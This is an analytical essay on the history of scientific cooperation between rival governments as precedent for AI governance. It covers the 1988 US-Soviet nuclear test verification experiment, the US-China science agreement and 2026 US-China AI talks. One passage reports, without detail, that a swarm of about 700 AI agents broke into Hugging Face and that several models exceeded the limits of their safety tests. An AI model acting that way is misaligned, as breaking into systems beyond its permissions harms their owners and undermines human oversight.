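The American stations were to be within 125 miles of the Semipalatinsk site. That June, the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* reported that Soviet scientists would set up theirs at similar distances from the Nevada site, on land the US government did not own. An American seismologist told the newspaper he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but thought the experiments could still be valuable.

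Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July. Soviet and American scientists ran the stations together. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* noted that month that there were no nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk to record because of the Soviet moratorium. The Americans learned about the local rock from the early work instead. In September 1987, after Soviet testing had resumed, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were and how well the ground carried high-frequency waves.

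Admitting foreign instruments to this area was a much stronger signal than attending a conference, because Soviet test sites had long been among the country's most secret places. The signal would have been stronger if the Soviets had been testing when the first American instruments arrived. The signal did little to persuade the Reagan administration. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory.

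The United States had also missed an earlier chance. In 1979 its negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted within months. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States decided that its technology export controls barred it from supplying the equipment.

The private project nevertheless led to a more lasting joint programme, which American universities and the Geological Survey started with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. Van der Vink and Paine report that by 1993, 11 of its stations were working in the former Soviet Union and seven more were on the way, while a similar number in the United States sent data to Russia.

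### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, an American system that measures an explosion from close by. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening it millisecond by millisecond. Recorders at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

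The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30%, for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. CORRTEX infers the yield from the motion of the ground, as a seismometer does, although the administration described the method as direct. In a hole 700 metres deep, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the cable changes the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the record analysts use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, readings over 4.5 milliseconds ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons. Analysts who knew from earlier tests which part to use got an average of 60.

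At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to test the methods together so that they could more easily settle how to verify the treaty. Under the plan for this Joint Verification Experiment, each country would carry out one explosion on its own territory, and scientists from both sides would measure both explosions. Soviet specialists first visited the Nevada site in January 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Measuring equipment travelled by air that spring, and the governments signed a detailed agreement in May.

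The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Several dozen Soviet scientists attended, and the Americans put CORRTEX cables both in the hole with the device and in the one beside it. The Washington Post reported that the system measured about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the Americans' preferred method had registered an American violation, while distant Soviet seismometers had put the yield at 140 kilotons.

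The American negotiator said the test was clearly below the limit. If the Soviet figure was right, CORRTEX read 11% to 16% too high, well within its stated accuracy. The United States was now relying on the argument that a measurement somewhat above a limit does not prove a violation, which it had rejected when Soviet tests seemed too large.

The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. That day, before anyone could have fully analysed the second test, the president declared that the two tests had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Outsiders could not check the claim later because the United States refused to release the Soviet test's yield. An NRDC scientist testified under oath that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had said his government did not object to publication. A lawsuit to obtain the data failed after the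 Soviet Union broke up.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing inside it

Each side had to let foreign scientists place instruments within metres of a nuclear device without revealing how the device worked, so it went into the ground inside a closed container. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes a photograph of American and Soviet specialists standing beside the container at Semipalatinsk before workers lowered it into the hole. The specialists could see the container's size and shape but not the device inside.

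The cable was a subtler risk. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse as well as a shock wave, and a nearby cable can pick up the pulse, which contains information about the device's design and performance. The two sides therefore discussed equipment to keep such signals from the visitors' recorders. A list of records at the National Archives shows that the Americans gave the Soviets an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a memo on intrusiveness.

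Secrecy about what was inside the device's container made the yield measurements less accurate. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes to the other end and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Different materials inside can add errors of 20% to 30%. To trust the result, the visitors needed either some information about the contents or a promise from the host to arrange them in an agreed way. The experiment gave both sides a reason to settle such rules before a treaty depended on them.

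None of these accounts describes a leaked weapon secret. The visitors presumably learned something about how the other side prepared its tests, but each host chose what to explode, and both countries had already tested hundreds of weapons, so they had less to learn than a country new to testing would.

### What the experiment gave the treaty

Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could measure the other's explosions on site, with cables like those used in 1988, and from designated seismic stations inside the other country. For tests above 35 kilotons, each side could inspect the other's site and take rock samples. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September.

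The 1988 experiment contributed most directly to the first of these measures. It had shown that each side would admit the other's people and had forced both sides to work out who would drill the holes and what the instruments could record. The seismic stations had a different origin. In June 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that comparing data from stations on Soviet soil with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose", yet the protocol included stations of this kind two years later. By then the private project had shown for years that the Soviet government would allow such stations.

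Official opinion may also have changed. The two governments exchanged yields from past tests in June 1988, and in February 1990 the president's annual report replaced the American charge of "likely" violations with the wording that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. A government had revised a formal accusation after better measurement, which is more than most joint projects achieved. But a new president had also taken office, and relations with Moscow were improving quickly.

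The treaty restricted very little by 1990. Missiles had become more accurate, so both sides had less need for large warheads, and designers could predict high yields from smaller tests. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, weeks before the protocol came into force, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

The CORRTEX method works only on an explosion that the host announces in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test under a complete ban. Soon after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, one senior official wrote that some people in the government saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on irrelevant experiments would help them resist demands for such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy worked. Joint research can provide the means of checking a treaty, but a government can also prolong the research to delay a stricter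 treaty.

Seismic methods proved more useful in the long run because they can detect unannounced tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government developing ways to prove software correct could work with similar projects abroad. It cites as precedents the 1988 experiment and the later International Monitoring System, a network of more than 330 facilities built to detect nuclear explosions anywhere.

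### Was it Gorbachev or the science?

A sceptic can attribute nearly all of this to Gorbachev's policy. He had already stopped Soviet tests when NRDC came to Moscow, and he wanted to show the world that a ban was possible. The scientists needed his government's permission to bring in their equipment. *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a Soviet leadership decision, records that permission. It is dated 9 July, the day the Americans set up their first station. The leadership endorsed a memo from senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers and a deputy head of the KGB, and told diplomats to inform Washington that the government supported the scientists' agreement.

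The decision also shows that the scientists acted first. They signed on 28 May, the officials wrote their memo on 25 June, and the leadership approved it two weeks later. A private group could propose something that the two governments were not negotiating, and the Soviet government could then adopt it. The project could not have continued without the politicians' consent, so *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, goes too far in arguing that such groups can achieve what politicians cannot. But the initiative did give Gorbachev a visible way to back his offer.

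The Soviets had also been willing to accept monitoring before Gorbachev. Moscow agreed to the station at Obninsk in 1979, under Brezhnev, but the Americans withdrew. Soviet policy therefore cannot fully explain the delay or its end. Ratifying the treaty also required an administration in Washington that wanted to do so.

The Soviet government accepted CORRTEX for political reasons, not because the evidence had convinced it. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the moratorium failed, his government had not wanted to offend Reagan and Bush while it sought larger agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons designers also liked CORRTEX as a way to divert pressure for a complete test ban.

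Political conditions therefore determined whether and when there would be a protocol, while the joint work largely determined what it could contain. The governments could probably have developed suitable methods later without NRDC, but they would have needed something like the 1988 experiment to write workable rules for measuring each other's explosions. Research was more closely connected to a binding commitment here than in Pugwash or Apollo–Soyuz, because the experiment tested the procedures that the negotiators needed.

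### Locks for nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, raised the question of secrecy in another form. The earliest were little more than combination locks or electrically driven switches. In later versions, a code operates a switch in the firing circuit, and entering several wrong codes disables the weapon.

Accounts differ on what the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear weapon safeguards, and when. The technology was new in June 1962, when *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) recorded President Kennedy's decision to buy the devices for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Bucknall and colleagues date the sharing of basic designs to the early 1960s. Other accounts mention an American offer in 1971. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) describes sharing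 with Russia only after the Cold War, when both countries declassified some warhead information to speed up cooperation on safety. Officials quoted in the article said that in the past the United States had shared "ideas — but not technologies".

These dates may refer to different episodes. The safest conclusion is that the Americans passed on the principle of the lock at some point during the Cold War, probably with a simple explanation of how to build one, and that closer cooperation on warhead safety came in the 1990s. None of these accounts describes the Americans handing over a working lock. It is also uncertain how much the information mattered, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons under strict central control.

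The idea was easy to share because a lock on the outside of a weapon reveals almost nothing about the weapon. In later designs, engineers bury the lock deep inside the warhead so that a thief cannot bypass it. These designs are harder to explain safely because explaining them means describing part of the warhead.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 added a legal obstacle. To help France in the 1970s, American scientists listened to French descriptions of warhead designs and indicated whether the French were on the right track. This limited what the Americans disclosed but required the French to reveal their own work, which a rival would be much less willing to do.

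After 2001 the Bush administration considered sharing the locks with Pakistan but decided that the law forbade it. Pakistani officials suspected that American components might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. In the 1990s the Clinton administration had refused to share the technology with China, fearing that it would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought such secrecy was nonsense and that every nuclear state should have the locks. RAND blames the failure to share with China and Pakistan on a lack of earlier contact between specialists, while Sanger and Broad give more weight to law and secrecy.

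## The US–China Science and Technology Agreement

The United States refused to give China information about locks for nuclear weapons, though it had given the Soviet Union some, but it offered China much more in civilian science. On 31 January 1979, four weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology in Washington. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, and it is still in force after several short gaps. The version the two governments signed in December 2024 is much narrower and excludes AI.

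### Why the two governments signed

Washington wanted to counter the Soviet Union by building ties with China, according to the Congressional Research Service. China wanted to modernise, and its universities were in a poor state. Cohen and Simon (2024) write that China gained most in the early years, which the United States partly intended because it hoped for a stable, modernising China. Critics are therefore right that the early exchanges favoured China, but this was largely US policy.

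As with the Soviet accords, the political decision came before the scientific cooperation. Carter had already decided to seek full relations when he sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to Beijing in July 1978. In October the two sides agreed to exchange students, more than two months before they recognised each other. Science helped to prepare the new relationship, but the two countries sought it because they had a common enemy in the Soviet Union.

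The agreement's 1979 Chinese text is short and general. It lists agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences and engineering, and allows for other fields. Both governments are to encourage contacts between universities and other organisations, as well as between agencies. The text guarantees no money, and all activity depends on available funds.

To start a joint project on influenza, for example, the American health department signs a protocol with its Chinese counterpart, and their specialists then settle who does what, who pays and who owns the results. The American departments of agriculture, energy and health have the largest share of the 30 or so protocols and 40 sub-agreements. The 1979 agreement also covered space, but since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred nearly all bilateral work between NASA and China.

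### Birth defects and influenza

Supporters of the agreement most often cite its results in public health. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy for the Washington research organisation CSIS, credits the agreement with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with better seasonal flu vaccines.

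The birth-defect study concerned neural tube defects, in which a baby's spine or skull fails to close in the first weeks of pregnancy, as in spina bifida. Earlier trials had shown that a large dose of folic acid, a B vitamin, protected women who had already had an affected pregnancy, and that a multivitamin containing it could prevent first cases. Nobody had yet shown that a small daily dose of folic acid alone would protect women in general.

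*Prevention of Neural-Tube Defects with Folic Acid in China* (Berry et al., 1999) reports a test of whether folic acid pills prevent these birth defects, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University. From 1993 to 1995, Chinese health workers in one northern and one southern region asked women to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from their premarital medical examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. The researchers then compared about 130,000 women who had taken the pills at some point with about 118,000 who had not.

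In the north, the defects affected 4.8 in every 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid, and 1.0 among those who took it around the time of conception. In the south, where the defects were rarer, the rates were 1.0 and 0.6. This amounts to one case prevented for every 263 women who took folic acid in the north, and one for every 2,500 in the south. The women chose whether to take the pills, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but diet or income alone would be hard-pressed to explain the nearly fivefold difference in the north.

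The study needed both countries. Northern China had one of the highest rates of these defects in the world and a system of premarital examinations that reached most women, while the CDC brought money and experience in running large studies. But the "millions" figure depends on how much of the later use of folic acid is credited to the study. Before the results appeared, American health officials had already recommended the same dose in 1992 and required manufacturers to add folic acid to flour by 1998. The study mattered more in China, which began giving free tablets to rural women in 2009.

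The influenza work built a surveillance system in China. Selected hospitals count patients with fever and a cough or sore throat and take swabs from some of them. Local laboratories test the swabs, and a national centre in Beijing studies the viruses and sends some abroad. The World Health Organization uses such samples to choose the strains for each season's vaccine. The CDC began supporting the Beijing centre in 2004. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2014 the network had 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals and was collecting 200,000 to 400,000 specimens a year, and that more than 2,500 Chinese health workers had received training with American support. Participants in the collaboration wrote the paper. China would surely have expanded its network anyway after the SARS epidemic of 2003, though probably more slowly.

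The system proved useful in March 2013, when people in eastern China began to die of a bird flu called H7N9. A decade of close laboratory work had made sharing easy. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on the day the government announced the first cases, and the CDC had a live sample within two weeks. But Beijing could still stop the sharing, and in 2018 The New York Times reported that China had been withholding newer H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year.

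### The case that it leaked

The best evidence of leakage comes from patents. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the agreement and that China had brought to market with no commercial benefit to the United States. The figure doesn't show how many of those inventions used American know-how or how many were worth much.

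One reason for the imbalance was that the agreement conflicted with a Chinese regulation on technology imports. The agreement called for the two sides to share ownership of joint inventions fairly, but the regulation gave any improvement to whoever made it, and made the foreign supplier liable if the technology infringed somebody else's rights. Mark Cohen, a lawyer and former US patent official, explains in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) that the science ministry, which negotiated the agreement for China, could not override the regulation because it came from the State Council, China's cabinet. An American partner could sign a fair contract under the agreement and then find that Chinese law gave the improvements to the Chinese partner.

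Some American companies made a similar complaint about the Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme that began in 2009 and involved more than 1,000 people from universities, national laboratories and industry. Officials on both sides praised it, and a former head of China's science ministry called it a model project. The companies said the programme ignored the risk of sharing basic American inventions and helped Chinese competitors in fields such as electric cars. China now leads the world in making electric cars, but large subsidies and a huge home market explain much more of that lead than one research centre could.

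The military case against the agreement is weaker. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House of Representatives committee on China, wrote in June 2024 that Beijing had "leveraged the STA [the agreement] to advance its military objectives" (Radio Free Asia, *US and China renew science sharing deal, but pare it back*, 2024). A year earlier, Republican members of the committee had pointed to a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched balloons to study the atmosphere. A Chinese balloon had since crossed the United States and passed over military sites. They also worried about joint research on analysing drone images to manage irrigation (see also Hall, *US and China sign five-year amended Science and Technology Agreement*, 2024). Both technologies have military uses, but weather balloons are more than a century old, and the lawmakers did not identify anything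 in a Chinese weapon that came from either project.

There might be better evidence if Congress had kept requiring reports on the agreement. From 2002, the law required the State Department, with the Defense and Commerce departments and the CIA, to report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy, military and industry. Congress repealed the requirement in 2016, just as concern was growing.

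Critics also say that access was unequal. In 2023 there were about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States, while 469 Americans were studying in China. In 2019 China cut off access to coronavirus research that the United States had helped to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The gap in student numbers mostly reflects where people wanted to study, and American universities gained fees and talent from the Chinese students. But cutting off access to work that a partner has helped pay for is a clear breach of reciprocity, and the pandemic made it a damaging one.

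### The reply from its defenders

Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy, told China Daily (2024) that more than 90% of the projects since 1979 had posed no threat to national security. His figure is a judgement rather than the result of an audit, and even if it is right, the remaining projects could include serious threats. But it fits the list of fields, since research on agricultural pests and air quality has little intelligence value.

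A stronger defence is that most collaboration, and probably most leakage, took place outside the agreement. Universities and companies did most of the joint research and needed no government protocol to do it. The US Trade Representative's 2018 investigation of China's technology practices covered pressure on companies to form joint ventures, unfair licensing rules, state-backed purchases of American firms and theft through computer networks. It did not cover joint work by government laboratories. The Corson panel had found much the same about the Soviet Union in 1982.

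This defence also weakens the case for the agreement, because if most joint science took place outside it, the agreement deserves little credit for that work. Seligsohn and Kennedy reply that Chinese officials always read the text as political approval for cooperation of every kind, including between universities. That is plausible in a system where researchers need permission to work with foreigners, but nobody has measured how many projects would have failed without the agreement.

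### The China Initiative

By the 2010s Chinese and American researchers were writing more papers with each other than with anyone else. China became the most frequent partner of American researchers in 2015, according to CSIS, or in 2013, according to Asia Times. Joint US–China papers fell after 2018, but China's work with the European Union kept growing.

In November 2018, six weeks after the two governments had renewed the science agreement, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged university scientists, mostly with hiding links to Chinese institutions from the agencies that funded them rather than with passing on secrets. Several of these cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which prosecutors brought in January 2021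 and dropped a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022, after critics had said that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had also been investigating grant holders with undisclosed foreign ties.

A count of papers cannot separate the effect of these investigations from that of the pandemic. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia et al., 2024) therefore compares two groups among more than 100,000 life scientists in the United States, those who had worked with partners in China before 2018 and those who had worked with partners in other foreign countries. Between 2018 and 2021, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when weighted by citations. The drop was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on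 Chinese partners. The pandemic affected both groups, though not quite equally, because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

The initiative also harmed Chinese science. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that researchers in China who had worked with Americans before the initiative saw the average quality of their papers and co-authors fall afterward. The decline was largest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. If the initiative was meant to slow Chinese research, it partly succeeded, but it also harmed American research.

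Fear may explain part of the American loss. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. None of these studies measured how much theft the investigations prevented, so they show that the investigations did harm but not whether the benefits outweighed it.

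### A harder renewal each time

*US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) says that the two governments had renewed the agreement about every five years without difficulty. The treaty records suggest that the difficulties began earlier. In each of the following cases, the agreement expired before the governments signed an extension, which they then backdated.

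| Agreement ran out | Extension signed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 31 January 2018 | about 3 months |
| April 2018 | 27 June 2018 | about 2 months |
| August 2018 | 22 September 2018 | nearly 4 weeks |
| August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | 4 days |
| August 2024 | 13 December 2024 | about 3½ months |

The September 2018 extension was the only one of the first four to change the agreement's terms. The U.S. State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) prints its new annex on intellectual property. Each side owns what its own people invent, and the two sides jointly own what they invent together. Each may use any invention from the joint work in its own territory. They negotiate rights elsewhere and may take account of how much each side contributed. Each side must promptly tell the other about its people's inventions, and either may ask to delay publication of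 the details for up to six months. If the two sides cannot agree on an invention that one country's law does not protect, either can end the project after three months.

These rules affect how to interpret the 400 patents, because a Chinese institute that sells a joint invention in China without paying the Americans may be doing what the annex allows. The annex also said that rules on importing technology must not prevent either side from getting its share, a provision aimed at the Chinese regulation. But China changed the regulation only in March 2019, a year after the United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization, so trade pressure, rather than the science agreement, seems to have brought about the change.

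By 2023 Republicans in Congress wanted to end the agreement. The Biden administration asked for a six-month extension to negotiate better terms, and in February 2024 the two governments agreed to another six months. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the State Department to notify Congress before any renewal, but it never became law. On 12 December 2024 Moolenaar urged the secretary of state to suspend the talks, arguing that a renewal would constrain the incoming Trump administration. The two governments signed the renewal the next day, as Reuters' *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China; Republicans cry foul* (2024) reports. The protocol extended the agreement for five years from 27 August 2024.

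Moolenaar's complaint about timing was fair, because the new administration would inherit the agreement. But the protocol gave Republicans much of what they wanted, and it allowed termination if the two sides could not settle a dispute.

State Department officials told Reuters that no joint work had stopped abruptly during the 2024 gap. Scientists can evidently carry on for a few months without a valid agreement if they expect a new one. They could not have continued indefinitely, because many agency protocols expire with the umbrella agreement. When the Soviet agreement lapsed in 1982, nobody expected a quick renewal, and the joint work ended.

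### What the 2024 text allows

The State Department published the new text in April 2025. The biggest change is that it covers only work between the two governments, while the earlier versions encouraged cooperation between universities and other organisations. China IPR calls this a mistake, because private researchers are more exposed than officials when relations are bad.

The new text also limits the subject matter. The State Department says the agreement covers only basic research and "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". Those technologies include AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. An American official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) earthquake sensor data as an example of research the agreement still covers. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese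 state weekly, adds climate, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality. The State Department must weigh the risks and benefits of any project that another American agency proposes.

Several clauses protect visiting scientists. One requires both governments to make their best efforts to let people and equipment in and out promptly and to give access to places, institutes and data. The 1979 text had nearly the same clause, although CSIS presents it as a response to worries about Americans doing fieldwork in China. Under a new provision, neither side "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse" or threaten people, or impose an exit ban (an order that stops someone from leaving the country), in connection with joint work.

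The sentence on detaining visitors is too weak to be the costly signal it could have been. It uses "should", where the clause on access uses "shall", and it covers only people involved in the joint work. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that China had stopped a US Commerce Department employee from leaving after he went there to visit family. The sentence would not have helped him, because he was not taking part in a project under the agreement.

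The third addition is an annex on data, which requires openness and reciprocity and gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they want to. American officials sought it partly because China's Data Security Law of 2021 had made it harder to take data out of the country. But all work under the agreement remains subject to each country's laws. If a Chinese hospital refuses to share flu data on legal grounds, the Americans can object under the annex but can't use it to get the data.

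China IPR finds another possible loophole in the translation. Where the English text has "regulations", the Chinese text has a word for a lower-ranking kind of rule, which might let Chinese ministries undo the terms on ownership by issuing such rules themselves. But the 1979 Chinese text used the same word in the same place. The problem may be real, but it probably reflects old wording that nobody corrected.

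### Whether AI safety research could fit

A joint project on the safety of advanced AI models would fall outside the agreement, because its exclusion of critical and emerging technologies does not distinguish between making AI more capable and making it safer. The White House's list of these technologies, updated in February 2024, includes technologies for improving AI safety, trust and security. That list does not define the agreement's terms, but an official reviewing a proposal would probably consult it.

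The restriction to government work is nearly as great an obstacle. Private companies own the leading American models, and companies and universities do most of the research on making such models safe. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, tests AI models, but it could do little with a Chinese partner unless the companies agreed, and they would have good reason to refuse.

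Some work related to AI might pass the American review. Agencies already have sub-agreements on standards and measurement, and a project on the statistics of testing could count as basic research. For example, a system that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, and the calculation becomes much harder when the trials resemble one another, as tests of AI systems usually do. Scientists could also use data that the agreement already covers to study why AI forecasts of floods or flu outbreaks go wrong. But mathematicians can publish work on test statistics without an agreement, and a project would be less likely to pass the review the more closely it dealt with actual AI systems.

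The exclusion applies only to this agreement, and nothing in the agreement would stop the two governments from signing a separate accord on AI safety. They have discussed AI through other channels. A new accord could copy this agreement's rules on inventions, data and visitors, but it would need different rules on subject matter and participants.

### Little sign of use since 2025

Neither government appears to have announced a new agency project under the agreement in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published *Shifting tech landscape*, a survey of scientific exchanges meant to show that cooperation was continuing. It mentioned the renewal, a seminar on science teaching in Fujian, a visit by Yale students to Beijing, engineering events in Hong Kong and unofficial talks on drones and AI, but no joint projects between government agencies. CGTN had good reason to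 mention any such project, so there was probably little to report. Older projects may be continuing quietly, since agencies do not publicise every exchange of data, such as earthquake readings. But Seligsohn and Kennedy, who support the agreement, wrote in 2025 that cooperation between the governments was still "highly constrained".

American policy accounts for much of this. According to China IPR, the press reported in April 2025 that the State Department would close the office responsible for science agreements. The new terms require the department to assess every proposed project, so closing that office would slow approvals even if nobody objected to the science. That month NIH also barred institutions in China from its restricted databases of medical and genetic records. It then stopped American grant holders from passing any grant money to foreign partners, which ruled out the usual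 way of paying for a joint medical study. Large cuts to American research budgets left agencies with less to spend on any cooperation.

In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities", mainly the unauthorised transfer of technology. The list has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, and now includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading universities. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher as saying that the list has spread beyond the universities traditionally linked to China's defence industry. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response. The list does not apply directly to the agreement, which no longer covers universities. But an American laboratory that wants Pentagon money now has a strong reason to avoid the listed institutions,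 and government scientists in both countries depend on university colleagues for much of their work.

The agreement runs until August 2029. Unlike the Soviet environmental agreement, it does not renew automatically, so it will end unless the American president who takes office in January 2029 decides within about seven months to extend it.

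## US–China government talks on AI

The renewed science agreement excludes AI, so the American and Chinese governments have discussed AI in separate talks, which began in 2024 and restarted in 2026. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but they had not announced any joint research.

### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm. Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would discuss the risks.

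The Biden administration held one round of talks on AI with the Chinese government, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Each side explained its approach to AI safety, but they issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American technology restrictions. Neither government committed to anything, including a second meeting.

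In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. They did not define human control, provide a way to check it, or say how far AI might shape the warnings and advice that reach a leader. The United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so even a government with bad intentions could have agreed without giving up much.

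### A restart through the trade talks

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Accounts differ on how much he and Xi settled about AI, but at most they committed their governments to further talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety following the summit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind.

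Both governments had new reasons for concern. In April the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July a swarm of about 700 AI agents from OpenAI, also American, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists other models that went beyond the limits of their safety tests that summer, including Gemini, from Google, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Because these failures involved both American and Chinese models, neither government could treat them as only the other country's problem.

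The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

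This arrangement differs greatly from the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials led. Bessent and He met often in 2026 and had their leaders' attention, which probably helped them agree quickly. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks, and neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry specialises in testing AI models. On 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible department, Beijing Daily reported.

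### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and by 26 September both governments had published what they agreed. The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Berkowitz (2026) reports its AI terms in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua published the Chinese account in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

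| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

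The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's list, published the same weekend, uses the term "AI". The two versions are otherwise almost identical, which is an improvement on Geneva.

In technical writing, superintelligence (SI) usually means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. A literal reading of "SI incidents" might therefore exclude every AI incident so far. The Trump administration clearly uses the term to mean AI in general, so this reading is unlikely to cause a dispute. But the wording shows how little the two governments had settled about the kind of event they promised to report.

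China's list of eight outcomes includes no joint research on AI, and Berkowitz reports none from the American list. Xi went further in the talks. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". That sounds like an invitation to do research together, but it is also a complaint about American export controls.

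### Why the timing of a warning matters

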